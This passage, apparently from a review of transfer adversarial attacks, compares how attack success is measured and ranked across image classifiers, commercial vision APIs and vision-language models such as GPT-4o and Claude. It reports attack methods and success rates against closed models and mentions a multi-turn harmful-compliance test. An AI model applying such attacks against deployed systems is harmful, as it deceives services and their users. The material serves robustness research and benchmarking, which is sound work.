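The test used only 100 images, so the small gap between MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM at equal iterations could be chance, and the reversal is weak evidence about which attack is better. But the jump from under 20% to nearly 80% is far too large to be chance. It shows that testing at the usual 40 iterations can badly understate the performance of an attack that takes little compute per iteration.

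Running an attack for longer doesn't always make it transfer better. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, untargeted success peaked after about ten iterations, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising to the end of the run. For the targeted attack on DenseNet-201, success stopped improving while the surrogate loss was still falling slightly. The surrogate loss is therefore no better than the surrogate error rate for deciding when to stop, and Suya and colleagues leave a better rule to future work.

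### Choosing a unit of cost

Iteration counts are easy to report but are an unreliable measure of running time, because the work per iteration varies between methods. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) notes that its method, SU, takes two forward passes per iteration, while SI, Admix and EMI take at least five. Comparing these methods at 300 iterations each would hide that difference.

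Counting gradient evaluations corrects for this and doesn't depend on the hardware. Li and colleagues used this count to build the baselines for VT, IR and TAIG, and it is the best measure for testing whether a new idea adds anything to plain averaging. But it leaves out all work outside the surrogate's passes. *ARMOR++* (2026), an attack on deepfake detectors, is an extreme case. Its reported number of surrogate passes excludes those used to combine its five component attacks. For every image, it also runs a vision-language model and a language model, each with 32 billion parameters, and these dominate the running time. The paper calls its count a lower bound on total computation and doesn't claim to use the same amount as the baselines.

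A backward pass through a Swin-B takes longer than one through a ResNet-50, so the same number of gradients can take different amounts of computation on different surrogates. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* finds that much of the computation repeats from one iteration to the next, which means the same attack could be implemented to run faster.

Running time covers every part of an attack and is the measure closest to the resources an attacker actually uses. But it also depends on the code and the machine. Suya and colleagues used a GTX 1080 Ti and Li and colleagues a V100, so their running times can't be usefully compared. Suya and colleagues ran one experiment at a time to get stable measurements, and limited every batch to five images so that the attack needing the most memory would fit. A lighter attack could have processed larger batches and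 probably gained more from the same half hour. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that both time and algorithmic measures have limitations, and chose time because the parts of an attack run at different speeds on different hardware.

Reporting time beside success is useful even without a full equal-time experiment. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026), more optimisation steps raised the average gain in success over ten targets from 21.2% to 35.27%, while the running time rose by 48%, from 1.96 to 2.91 seconds. A reader can then ask what the baseline would achieve if it ran 48% longer.

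The most suitable unit depends on the attacker. Someone who needs to alter one image can let every attack run until its success levels off, since even six minutes per image, the allowance in the 30-minute test, is practical. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue on similar grounds that limiting a real attacker to a few iterations makes little sense. An attack that averages over copies can stop gaining from more iterations but still gain from more copies, so both numbers would have to rise until neither helps. For an attacker with a million images, six minutes each would take more than eleven years on one graphics card, and a faster attack with a lower success rate may fool the target on more images in the same time.

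## Commercial services and models without shared labels

Two attacks with equal budgets and equal computation are comparable only if success is defined the same way for both. ImageNet meets this condition because the surrogate and the target each choose one label from the same list of 1,000. A commercial image service has its own list and usually returns several labels with confidence scores. A vision-language model answers questions about an image in text and has no list of labels. The researcher has to decide which answers count as errors, and that decision can change the success rate more than the choice of attack does.

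These services also hide their preprocessing. Li and colleagues could run TA-Bench's targets with and without resizing and cropping, but outsiders can't do that with a commercial service. A low success rate may mean that the model is robust, or only that the service's preprocessing blurred the perturbation.

### Four image services in 2022

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao and colleagues sent adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They applied 180 combinations of surrogates and attack settings to the same 200 photographs, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes, which gave 36,000 adversarial images. A second test of the same size used photographs of faces, which AWS, Aliyun and Baidu classified as male or female. Google's service didn't support this task.

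Ordinary accuracy fails for commercial services that can return several correct labels for one image. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. All three labels fit, but checking only the first would count the response as an error.

Mao and colleagues therefore built a dictionary for each service. They read its responses to the unaltered photographs of each class $c$ and picked by hand the labels that fit, which gives a set $M_c$. They also ignored labels below a confidence threshold σ. It was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, which attach low scores to many of their labels. If $P$ is the list of labels $l$ and scores $s$ that the service returns, then

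$$c \text{ matches } P \iff \text{some } (l, s) \in P \text{ has } l \in M_c \text{ and } s > \sigma$$

An untargeted attack succeeds when the correct class no longer matches any label the service returns, and a targeted attack succeeds when the wrong class that the surrogate chose does match one. An image can succeed as a targeted attack but fail as an untargeted one, because the service may return labels for both classes.

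If the dictionary omits acceptable labels, untargeted success looks too high and targeted success too low, and if it is too broad, the reverse happens. Some entries were broad, such as "sports" for baseball. Mao and colleagues argue that this did little harm, since untargeted rates were still substantial and targeted rates still small. They also calculated the rates over all the images sent, so a photograph that the service had failed to recognise before the attack still counts as a success.

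The two rules rank the services differently. Averaged over all settings with ResNet surrogates, Baidu had the second-highest untargeted rate but the lowest targeted rate, 2.9%. Aliyun had the lowest untargeted rate, but its targeted rate of 9.7% was close to Google's 10.0%. Mao and colleagues advise against using these numbers to compare the services' robustness, because the thresholds, classes and dictionaries were specific to the study.

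Several results differed from earlier laboratory findings:

| Earlier laboratory finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Average targeted rates of 2.9% to 10.0% |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | On objects, ResNets of three depths did equally well, and VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | No architecture was consistently best |
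| A larger gap between the surrogate's top two raw scores helps | The gap between the top two probabilities predicted success better |

The first difference is partly due to the success rule. The attacker's target was whatever wrong class the surrogate chose, which is easier to reach than a class fixed in advance, and an attack succeeded if the service included that class anywhere among its confident labels. Another laboratory result did carry over, with FGSM's error rate about seven points higher than PGD's.

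### One label on Google Cloud Vision

Zhao and colleagues used a simpler rule when they tested their 23 attacks and the PGD baseline on Google Cloud Vision at 16/255. They counted a success whenever the service's first label for the attacked image differed from its first label for the original. This rule needs no dictionary, and unaltered images always score zero. But it also counts a change from "dog" to "mammal", although both labels are correct.

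PGD succeeded on 55% of images, compared with 21.2% on the ViT in the same study. In the regression by Mao and colleagues, PGD's error rate on Google's service was between 22% and 25%, even with a larger budget of 25.5/255. Counting any new first label as a success probably explains much of this gap, but not all of it, because the surrogates, the iterations and probably the service itself had also changed between the two studies. Sending the service harmless edits of the images, such as a slight crop, would show how often the first label changes without an attack.

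The test used 100 images per attack to limit its cost. Fifteen of the 23 attacks scored between 59% and 68%, too close to rank on so few images. The generator attack GAPF, at 94%, is clearly ahead of PGD. Zhao and colleagues conclude that generator attacks do best here too, though one of the five, TTP, reached only 67%.

### X-TransferBench and drops in task score

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. It can classify an image by comparing it with any set of written labels, and many vision-language models use a CLIP image encoder. An attacker can therefore push an image's embedding away from the original without using labels.

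Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, did this with a single perturbation for every image, under an L∞ budget of 12/255. They published a collection of such perturbations as X-TransferBench, which lets other researchers add the same patterns to their own test images. Their targets were nine CLIP encoders and four open vision-language models, on tasks from classification to captioning. To put all the tasks on one scale, they measured the relative drop in each task's usual score:

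$$\text{ASR} = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{adv}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

For classification, $s$ is accuracy. An encoder whose accuracy falls from 60% to 24% has an ASR of 60%, and the errors it makes without the attack don't inflate the result. For captioning, $s$ is CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people. The perturbation lowered the CIDEr score of OpenFlamingo-3B, one of the four vision-language models, by 53.3% on a standard captioning dataset, but this doesn't mean that 53.3% of its captions were wrong. The rate is negative if the score rises under attack, as it did slightly with an earlier attack, AdvCLIP, which had a rate of −0.9% on the same test.

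The strongest version of X-Transfer, which could draw on 64 surrogate encoders, averaged 75.6% in classification, compared with 51.6% for the best earlier attack. The same objective reached 48.4% with one surrogate and 69.2% with 16, or 66.9% when the attack chose among the 16 at random. Most of the gain therefore came from the larger pool of surrogates, as in TransferBench.

Retrieval, where a model finds the caption that belongs to an image or the reverse, needs a different rule for attack success. *A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (2026) takes the matches that were correct before the attack and counts how many drop out of the top $k$ results. Its main comparison uses $k = 10$, whereas Huang and colleagues report the drop in first-place matches, which is easier to cause.

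### Judging a caption

Attacks on commercial vision-language models are usually targeted, meaning that the attacker alters one picture so that the model describes it as if it were a second one of their choosing. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which builds such images using three CLIP encoders, and evaluated it in two ways that later papers adopted.

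The first measure is caption similarity. The target model describes both the altered image and the attacker's chosen picture, and a language model judge scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li, Zhao and colleagues count a score above 0.3 as a success. Their instructions to the judge define 0.3 to 0.5 as "same general theme but different descriptions". The second measure is the keyword matching rate. People write a few keywords for each chosen picture, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checks which of them the description of the altered image contains or paraphrases.

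The next table gives M-Attack's results on 100 images at 16/255.

| Success rule | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
| At least one keyword | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| More than half of the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All keywords | 13% | 11% | 3% |

The success rate of over 90% in the paper's title comes from the first row. Caption-similarity success on GPT-4o also rose with the perturbation budget, from 26% at 4/255 to 82% at 8/255. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), which introduced FOA-Attack, also found that success on GPT-4o fell as the keyword rule tightened, from 92% to 76% to 27%.

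The loosest keyword rule seems to count some matches even when an attack has no effect. AttackVLM, an older attack, matched at least one keyword in 8% of GPT-4o's descriptions at all three budgets, while its caption-similarity rate stayed at 1% or 2%. Since quadrupling the budget did not raise the keyword rate, the matches are probably coincidental. Scoring descriptions of the unaltered images would settle this.

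Rules that count only targeted success also leave out other damage. When earlier attacks failed against Gemini 2.0, 45% to 76% of its responses were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". An attacker who only wanted to prevent a correct description might count these as successes. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports a success rate and also measures untargeted damage as a fall in CLIP similarity between the image and the generated text. In one comparison, two attacks had average similarities of 0.306 and 0.303, but success rates of 38.4% and 46.0%. The second attack was stronger on both measures, but its lead looked much larger in success rate.

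### Thresholds

Li, Zhao and colleagues used several similarity thresholds instead of keywords for their test on 1,000 images, because keywords take too long to write. They compared M-Attack with AnyAttack, which uses a trained generator.

| Similarity threshold | GPT-4o, AnyAttack | GPT-4o, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, AnyAttack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
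| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On GPT-4o, M-Attack has a higher success rate than AnyAttack at every threshold, but the ratio grows from two at 0.3 to more than seven at 0.5. On Claude 3.5, the order reverses between the first two rows, but the gaps are only 17 and 9 images, so neither attack has a dependable lead.

On every model, the success rates are the same at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, and the same at 0.6 and 0.7. The judge evidently gives only a few round-number scores, so it matters whether success requires "at least 0.5" or "more than 0.5". If the table counts scores equal to the threshold as successes, requiring more than 0.5 would cut M-Attack's rate on GPT-4o from 61.4% to 39.9%.

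Papers from 2026 use both forms and other thresholds. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested 15 models with 1,000 image pairs at 16/255 and required a score above 0.5 from a GPT-4o judge. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) accepts a score of 0.3 or more. Success rates from these two papers can't be compared, even for the same attack and model.

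Publishing the whole curve avoids choosing a threshold. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) plots success at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on 19 models. If $s_i$ is the similarity score for image $i$,

$$\text{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i > \tau]$$

The area under this curve equals the average score, which many papers report beside the success rate. Relative gaps between attacks often widen as the threshold gets stricter, because both success rates become small. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents such a widening as evidence that its attack reproduces the chosen content more closely. At a threshold of 0.8, its attack has an average success rate of 19%, against 11% for both M-Attack and FOA-Attack. That is a real lead at a strict threshold, but the widening ratio adds little further evidence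 of closer reproduction.

### Changing the judge

A curve still depends on which judge gives the scores. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) tests starting an attack from a learned perturbation instead of a random one. Two judges, Qwen-3.8-27B and GPT 6.1 Terra, scored the same descriptions of the same altered images. The method raised the average score equally under both judges, but the success rate at a threshold of 0.5 rose less under the more lenient judge, which already counted most of the images as successes.

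In a hypothetical example, a strict judge scores four descriptions 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.7, and a better attack raises each score by 0.1. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, the number of successes rises from one to three. A lenient judge that scores every description 0.2 higher would count four successes both before and after. The average score rises by 0.1 under both judges, but the success rate rises by 50 percentage points under the strict judge and not at all under the lenient one.

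The choice of judge can have a large effect on evaluations of harmful responses. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for multi-turn safety tests, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge the same 190 turns with the same instructions, and they agreed on 83.7%. GPT-4o found that the tested model had fully complied with the harmful request in 12.1% of turns, and GPT-5.2 in 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements over full compliance, GPT-4o was the judge that found it, so averaging over more turns would not have removed the difference. The platform adopted GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-4o was also one of the models under test. Evaluations of image attacks have the same overlap when GPT-4o both describes the images and checks its own descriptions for keywords.

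These tests didn't use image perturbations, so the size of the gap may not carry over to attacks that do. The remedy still applies because the descriptions are only text. If researchers publish them, anyone can rescore old and new attacks with one judge, without paying for new queries or depending on a commercial model that may have changed.

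## Which attacks the benchmarks rank best

Several teams have tested many transfer attacks under one set of rules, so readers can check whether the teams' rankings agree. The largest collection is in the 2026 review by Wang and colleagues, which sorts more than a hundred attacks into six categories. Zheng and colleagues tested 30 attacks for BlackboxBench, and Li and colleagues tested a similar number for TA-Bench.

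The teams rank some attacks that their own members devised. The review's lead author devised SIA, which transforms each block of the image differently, and Li and colleagues devised MoreBayesian. A high rank for either attack is stronger evidence when it comes from another team.

### The review's category winners

The review's averages cover 13 models, and most of the attacks it reviews use a ResNet-50 surrogate with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The last column below excludes the ResNet-50 from the average, or all four surrogates for ensembles.

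| Category | Attacks | Best attack | Published average | Average without surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 27 | MEF | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| Input transformation | 19 | OPS | 91.2% | 90.4% |
| Advanced objective | 17 | BFA | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| Model-related | 27 | DRA | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Ensemble | 8 | MBA (MoreBayesian) | 74.1% | 63.0% |
| Generator | 7 | LTP | 75.1% | 73.0% |

The surrogate matters little for these winners, apart from the ensemble attack. It matters more for weak attacks such as FGSM and I-FGSM.

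OPS and DRA stand out even on the adversarially trained model, where most attacks barely raise the error rate above its ordinary level of about 39%. OPS raises it to 60.9%, overturning roughly a third of the model's correct answers, and DRA raises it to 70.8%, overturning roughly half. OPS averages gradients over many image transformations and random perturbations, and DRA fine-tunes the surrogate.

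Wang and colleagues advise against ranking the categories, because an attacker can combine methods from several of them. The categories also differ in the data and models an attacker needs.

### Newer attacks that trail older ones

MI-FGSM, published in 2018, averages 38.3% in the review. Among later attacks, AI-FGTM averages 36.3%, PC-I-FGSM 38.3% and GRA 67.9%. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in the review have a lower average than its 52.7%. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the original papers made unfair comparisons.

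VMI-FGSM uses more computation than AI-FGTM, which explains part of the gap. It samples about 20 noisy neighbours of the image at every iteration, whereas AI-FGTM computes one gradient. MI-FGSM is a fairer baseline for AI-FGTM, but AI-FGTM still scores two points below it. GRA also averages over neighbours, so VMI-FGSM is its natural baseline, and GRA scores 15 points higher.

The same thing happens with input transformations. DIM, the review's name for DI with momentum, uses one copy of the image per iteration and averages 49.6%. DEM averages the gradients of several resized copies and reaches 68.1%. Of the 15 attacks listed after DEM, seven score lower, one ties and seven score higher, one of them by only 0.6 points.

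Among ensembles, plain averaging of four surrogates reaches 66.8%. Only two of the seven more elaborate methods beat it. MBA leads by 7.3 points and AdaEA, which adjusts the weight of each surrogate, by 0.3. In Wang and colleagues' own table, SVRE (66.2%), SMER (65.3%) and CWA (59.7%) score lower than plain averaging, although they conclude that methods with adaptive weights or gradient adjustments outperform it. In TransferBench, Brau and colleagues similarly found that using queries to adjust an ensemble's weights added little or nothing.

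The low ranks of Ghost Networks and LGV in the ensemble table are also hard to interpret. The caption lists four surrogates for every attack, supposedly including Inception v3, but Ghost Networks fools Inception v3 on only 51.6% of images and LGV on 80.6%, while the other six attacks fool it on at least 96%. Ghost Networks and LGV probably used fewer surrogates, in which case their low averages don't measure the quality of their ideas.

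### Causes of unfair comparison

Wang and colleagues trace many misleading results to the choice of baseline. Some papers on input transformations compare a new attack with gradient-based attacks instead of with other transformations. Admix, for example, averages 56.6%, which beats VMI-FGSM and most other gradient-based attacks of its time but trails DEM, another input transformation, by more than 11 points.

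A second cause is the version of the model. Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks, now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and these resist attacks better than the old ones. Two papers that name "ResNet-50" may therefore have attacked targets of different difficulty. Wang and colleagues recommend the new weights.

Some researchers also test adversarial images with fractional pixel values, which an attacker couldn't deliver in a standard image file because it stores only whole levels from 0 to 255. Saving the image changes each value by up to half a level, which is about 3% of a 16/255 budget but 12.5% of a 4/255 budget. Wang and colleagues recommend saving images as PNG or JPG before testing them. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, but JPG compression can also remove part of the perturbation.

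Wang and colleagues ask authors to report extra computation, but their review gives no running times or gradient counts beside its success rates, so readers can't tell how much of MEF's or OPS's lead comes from computation.

In the review's table of advanced objectives, some averages don't match the rates beside them. For example, FIA's 13 rates average 41.0%, but the published average is 38.6%. A gap of two or three points in that table is therefore not a sound basis for ranking attacks.

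### Targeted attacks in the review

For targeted attacks, the top methods in the review are L2T among input transformations (56.6%), M3D among generators (46.8%), SASD-WS among ensembles (42.2%) and CFM among advanced objectives (37.7%). L2T learns which combination of transformations to apply at each iteration. CFM mixes the internal activations of the adversarial image with those of unaltered images.

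L2T's win is surprising because it was designed for untargeted attacks. It does at least as well on all 13 models as Everywhere, which was built for targeted attacks and averages 41.3%. The five transformations in the table designed for untargeted attacks average 31.9%, and the four built for targeted attacks average 20.7%. Wang and colleagues, however, write that transformations built for targeted attacks generally do better, and they describe Everywhere as the strongest. Their claim does hold for advanced objectives, where all five attacks built for targeted use beat both untargeted ones.

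Wang and colleagues write that targeted attacks on a network's internal features consistently beat attacks on its final scores, though this conclusion also depends on counting the surrogate. CFM's results support the claim, but FFT's don't, and FFT also works on internal features.

| Attack | ResNet-50 surrogate | Average over 13 models | Average over the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit (final scores) | 57.2% | 14.8% | 11.2% |
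| FFT (internal features) | 97.3% | 13.3% | 6.3% |

The two attacks succeed about equally often over all 13 models, but Logit succeeds almost twice as often on the 12 models other than the surrogate. Its 57.2% success rate on the surrogate is strangely low, because a targeted attack with 300 iterations and full access to the model normally succeeds almost every time. This may be because the Logit run used a different version of ResNet-50 from the one in the test.

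### BlackboxBench's winners

Zheng and colleagues tested every attack under two goals and two norms. These are the best attacks on ImageNet in each of their categories, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Category | Untargeted, L∞ | Targeted, L∞ | Untargeted, L2 | Targeted, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data (input transformation) | SIA | SIA | SIA | SIA |
| Optimisation | PGN | PGN | VT | NI |
| Feature | NAA | NAA | NAA | NAA |
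| Model | DRA | Bayesian Attack | Bayesian Attack | Bayesian Attack |

Zheng and colleagues find that SIA is the strongest untargeted attack across categories and that Bayesian Attack, their name for MoreBayesian, is the strongest targeted one. They call the difference between the two marginal. They consider retraining the surrogate the most promising approach, because all attacks of this type except two simple baselines did well, even on the harder targeted task. One of those baselines is GhostNet (Ghost Networks in the review). They also note that retraining takes more computation.

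Retrained surrogates also rank high on BlackboxBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. In one setting, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and nine targets, Bayesian Attack averages 82.1% and LGV 81.6%, against 48.0% for DI, 33.6% for MI-FGSM and 28.8% for I-FGSM. GhostNet reaches 73.3%, although it was weak on ImageNet, so its rank depends on the dataset. These averages include results on the surrogate itself. In another setting with the same surrogate, LGV leads Bayesian Attack by 0.8 points, so the order of the two isn't stable.

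Several rankings change with the budget. As ε grows, most attacks' success rates rise at a similar pace. Those of FIA, NAA, DRA and IAA rise faster, so these four attacks do very well at large budgets and fall behind at small ones. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the four attacks adding patterns that resemble another object, which need a larger budget to become recognisable. In one example, IAA made the target model classify a picture of a dam as a bubble, but only once the bubble-like pattern was strong enough.

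They also found that, with an adjusted step size, the 50-iteration versions of MI, NI and PI came close to the ten-iteration results or beat them. The decline of momentum attacks in long runs therefore comes largely from the step size, and an evaluation that keeps the step size fixed over a long run puts these attacks at a disadvantage.

Zheng and colleagues then combined 15 attacks into 98 pairs. Pairs that included SIA averaged 75.1% success. The best, at 78.5%, combined SIA with a plain ensemble that averages the raw scores of several models. This result is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't show that the two methods work unusually well together, because the pair uses more surrogates than SIA alone.

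### TAA-Bench and the missing ranking

*Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents TAA-Bench, a code library with ten attacks and ten models. It is separate from the similarly named TA-Bench. The attacks are I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM, SI-NI-FGSM, SSA, NAA, DANAA, MIG, AdvGAN and GE-AdvGAN. The paper gives no success rates, so it has no ranking to compare with those of the other benchmarks.

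The selection would also limit any ranking based on it. Jin and colleagues excluded attacks with many hyperparameters because their results are hard to reproduce. Two of the ten attacks they included, DANAA and GE-AdvGAN, are their own. All ten models are convolutional networks from the ResNet and Inception families, four of them adversarially trained. The baseline is I-FGSM, one of the weakest methods in the literature, and any attack that beats it counts as an improvement.

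The 2026 review tested eight of the ten under the same settings. SSA, which varies the image's frequency content before computing each gradient, ranked first with 68.7%, followed by DANAA with 56.6% and GE-AdvGAN with 52.2%.

### Positions across benchmarks

Some attacks have different names in different benchmarks, which hides part of the overlap. MoreBayesian, Bayesian Attack and MBA are the same method, and LTP in the review is GAPF in TA-Bench. PI-FGSM, however, refers to two different methods. In the review it is a patch-wise attack, which spreads any excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels, while in TA-Bench and BlackboxBench it is a momentum method that looks ahead along the previous gradient.

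The table below compares attacks that appear in at least two benchmarks.

| Attack | Review, Wang and colleagues | BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues | TA-Bench, Li and colleagues | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoreBayesian | first of 8 ensembles | best targeted attack | third of 4 retrained surrogates on I-FGSM, first on the stronger back-end | |
| LGV | seventh of 8 ensembles | close to MoreBayesian on CIFAR-10 | last of 4 on I-FGSM, second on the stronger back-end | |
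| DRA | first of 27 model-related attacks | best model attack, untargeted L∞ | second of 4 on I-FGSM, last on the stronger back-end | |
| SIA | sixth of 19 transformations | best untargeted attack | | |
| PGN | second of 27 gradient-based attacks | best optimisation attack under L∞ | | |
| OPS | first of 19 transformations | | | first in all three tests from a standard ResNet-50 in *Shared Vulnerabilities* |
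| LTP / GAPF | first of 7 generators | | first of 5 generators | beats the newer BIA by 9 points, Zhao and colleagues |
| VT against MI | VT ahead by 14 points | VT ahead by 19 on CIFAR-10 | VT behind an equal-cost baseline | VT behind DI at equal copies, Zhao and colleagues |
| Admix against DI | Admix ahead by 7 | Admix ahead by 3 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 | DI is part of the best back-end, which Admix makes worse | DI ahead by 14, Zhao and colleagues |
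| FIA against NAA | too close to rank | NAA ahead | NAA ahead on average on I-FGSM | FIA ahead by 3, Zhao and colleagues |
| LinBP against SGM | tie | LinBP ahead by 2.5 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50 | SGM ahead on average | LinBP better on convolutional targets, SGM on transformers, Yu and colleagues |

SIA's rankings in the review and BlackboxBench are compatible. All five transformations that beat it in the review come later in the review's chronological list, and BlackboxBench covers attacks only up to 2023.

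Admix ranks above DI in the review but below it in the equal-copy test by Zhao and colleagues, because the review uses several copies for Admix and only one for DIM. DEM, which is close to DI with several copies, beats Admix in the review.

The tie between LinBP and SGM in the review also hides a difference between target types that Yu and colleagues had found earlier. LinBP averages 72% on the review's three convolutional targets other than the surrogate, against 65% for SGM, but SGM leads by 34% to 31% on the four transformers. Changing the mix of targets could therefore put either attack ahead in the overall average.

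The benchmark results conflict most on FIA. The review and Zhao et al. both used a ResNet-50 surrogate with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran MI for ten iterations.

| Target | MI, review | FIA, review | MI, Zhao and colleagues | FIA, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 37.4% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 88.4% |
| ViT | 14.5% | 12.6% | 31.4% | 61.8% |

FIA adds more than 30 points to MI's rates in one benchmark and almost nothing in the other. The number of iterations is a likely cause, because FIA ran for ten iterations in the review and 50 in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. Zheng and colleagues found that feature attacks need about 50 iterations to come close to their best result. But the gap is so large that the version of the ResNet-50 and the layer under attack may matter too. Neither benchmark is enough to establish whether FIA is a strong attack.

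TI's rank depends on both its implementation and the targets. The original TI smooths the gradient as a quick approximation to shifting the image. The review uses this approximation and finds that TI does slightly worse than plain MI on standard targets other than the surrogate (31% against 34%), but better on the five defences (38% against 32%), mostly because of DiffPure. The review's overall averages, 38.8% for TI and 38.3% for MI, obscure these differences. Li and colleagues shift the image itself, which they found more effective, and TI is part of their strongest back-end.

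### Gains that repeat and gains that don't

Zheng and colleagues see a clear upward trend in attack strength over seven years, and the review's data support this for the best attacks. In its gradient-based table, the highest average rises from 38.3% for MI-FGSM to 52.7% for VMI-FGSM, 67.9% for GRA, 70.6% for PGN and 77.5% for MEF. But only four of the 21 attacks listed after VMI-FGSM beat every attack listed before them. A new attack that outperforms the baselines in its own paper is therefore more likely than not to do worse than an attack that was already available.

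The best-supported gains come from varied input transformations and from retraining the surrogate. DI beats plain I-FGSM in every benchmark that tested both, and SIA and OPS extend the same idea with large gains. OPS leads in three separate studies, including one by Fenaux and colleagues, where it was the best attack from undefended surrogates against defended CIFAR-10 models. MoreBayesian ranks near the top in work by two teams that didn't design it. It also keeps its advantage with the stronger back-end in TA-Bench, with which NAA loses its average lead.

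PGN's lead is less certain. Two teams rank it highly under L∞, so its ranking doesn't depend on one set of targets. But PGN, like VT, uses gradients from several points near the image, and a simpler attack that computed the same number of gradients beat VT. None of these benchmarks compares PGN or MEF with a simpler attack in this way, so their leads could come partly from averaging gradients.

DRA seems to have an advantage only in a particular setting. It is one of the strongest attacks at 16/255 with a simple back-end, but at 8/255 with strong augmentation it does worse than the unmodified surrogate. Momentum variants such as NI add little to MI. NI is 1.7 points ahead in the review, but the two are almost level in TA-Bench and BlackboxBench's CIFAR-10 results. Reweighting the models in an ensemble has not reliably helped either.

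This evidence comes mostly from standard targets and surrogates. Djilani and colleagues argue that the conclusions of earlier benchmarks don't carry over to modern robust models. The study by Fenaux and colleagues supports this, because OPS lost its lead to VNI once the attacker could use a defended surrogate.
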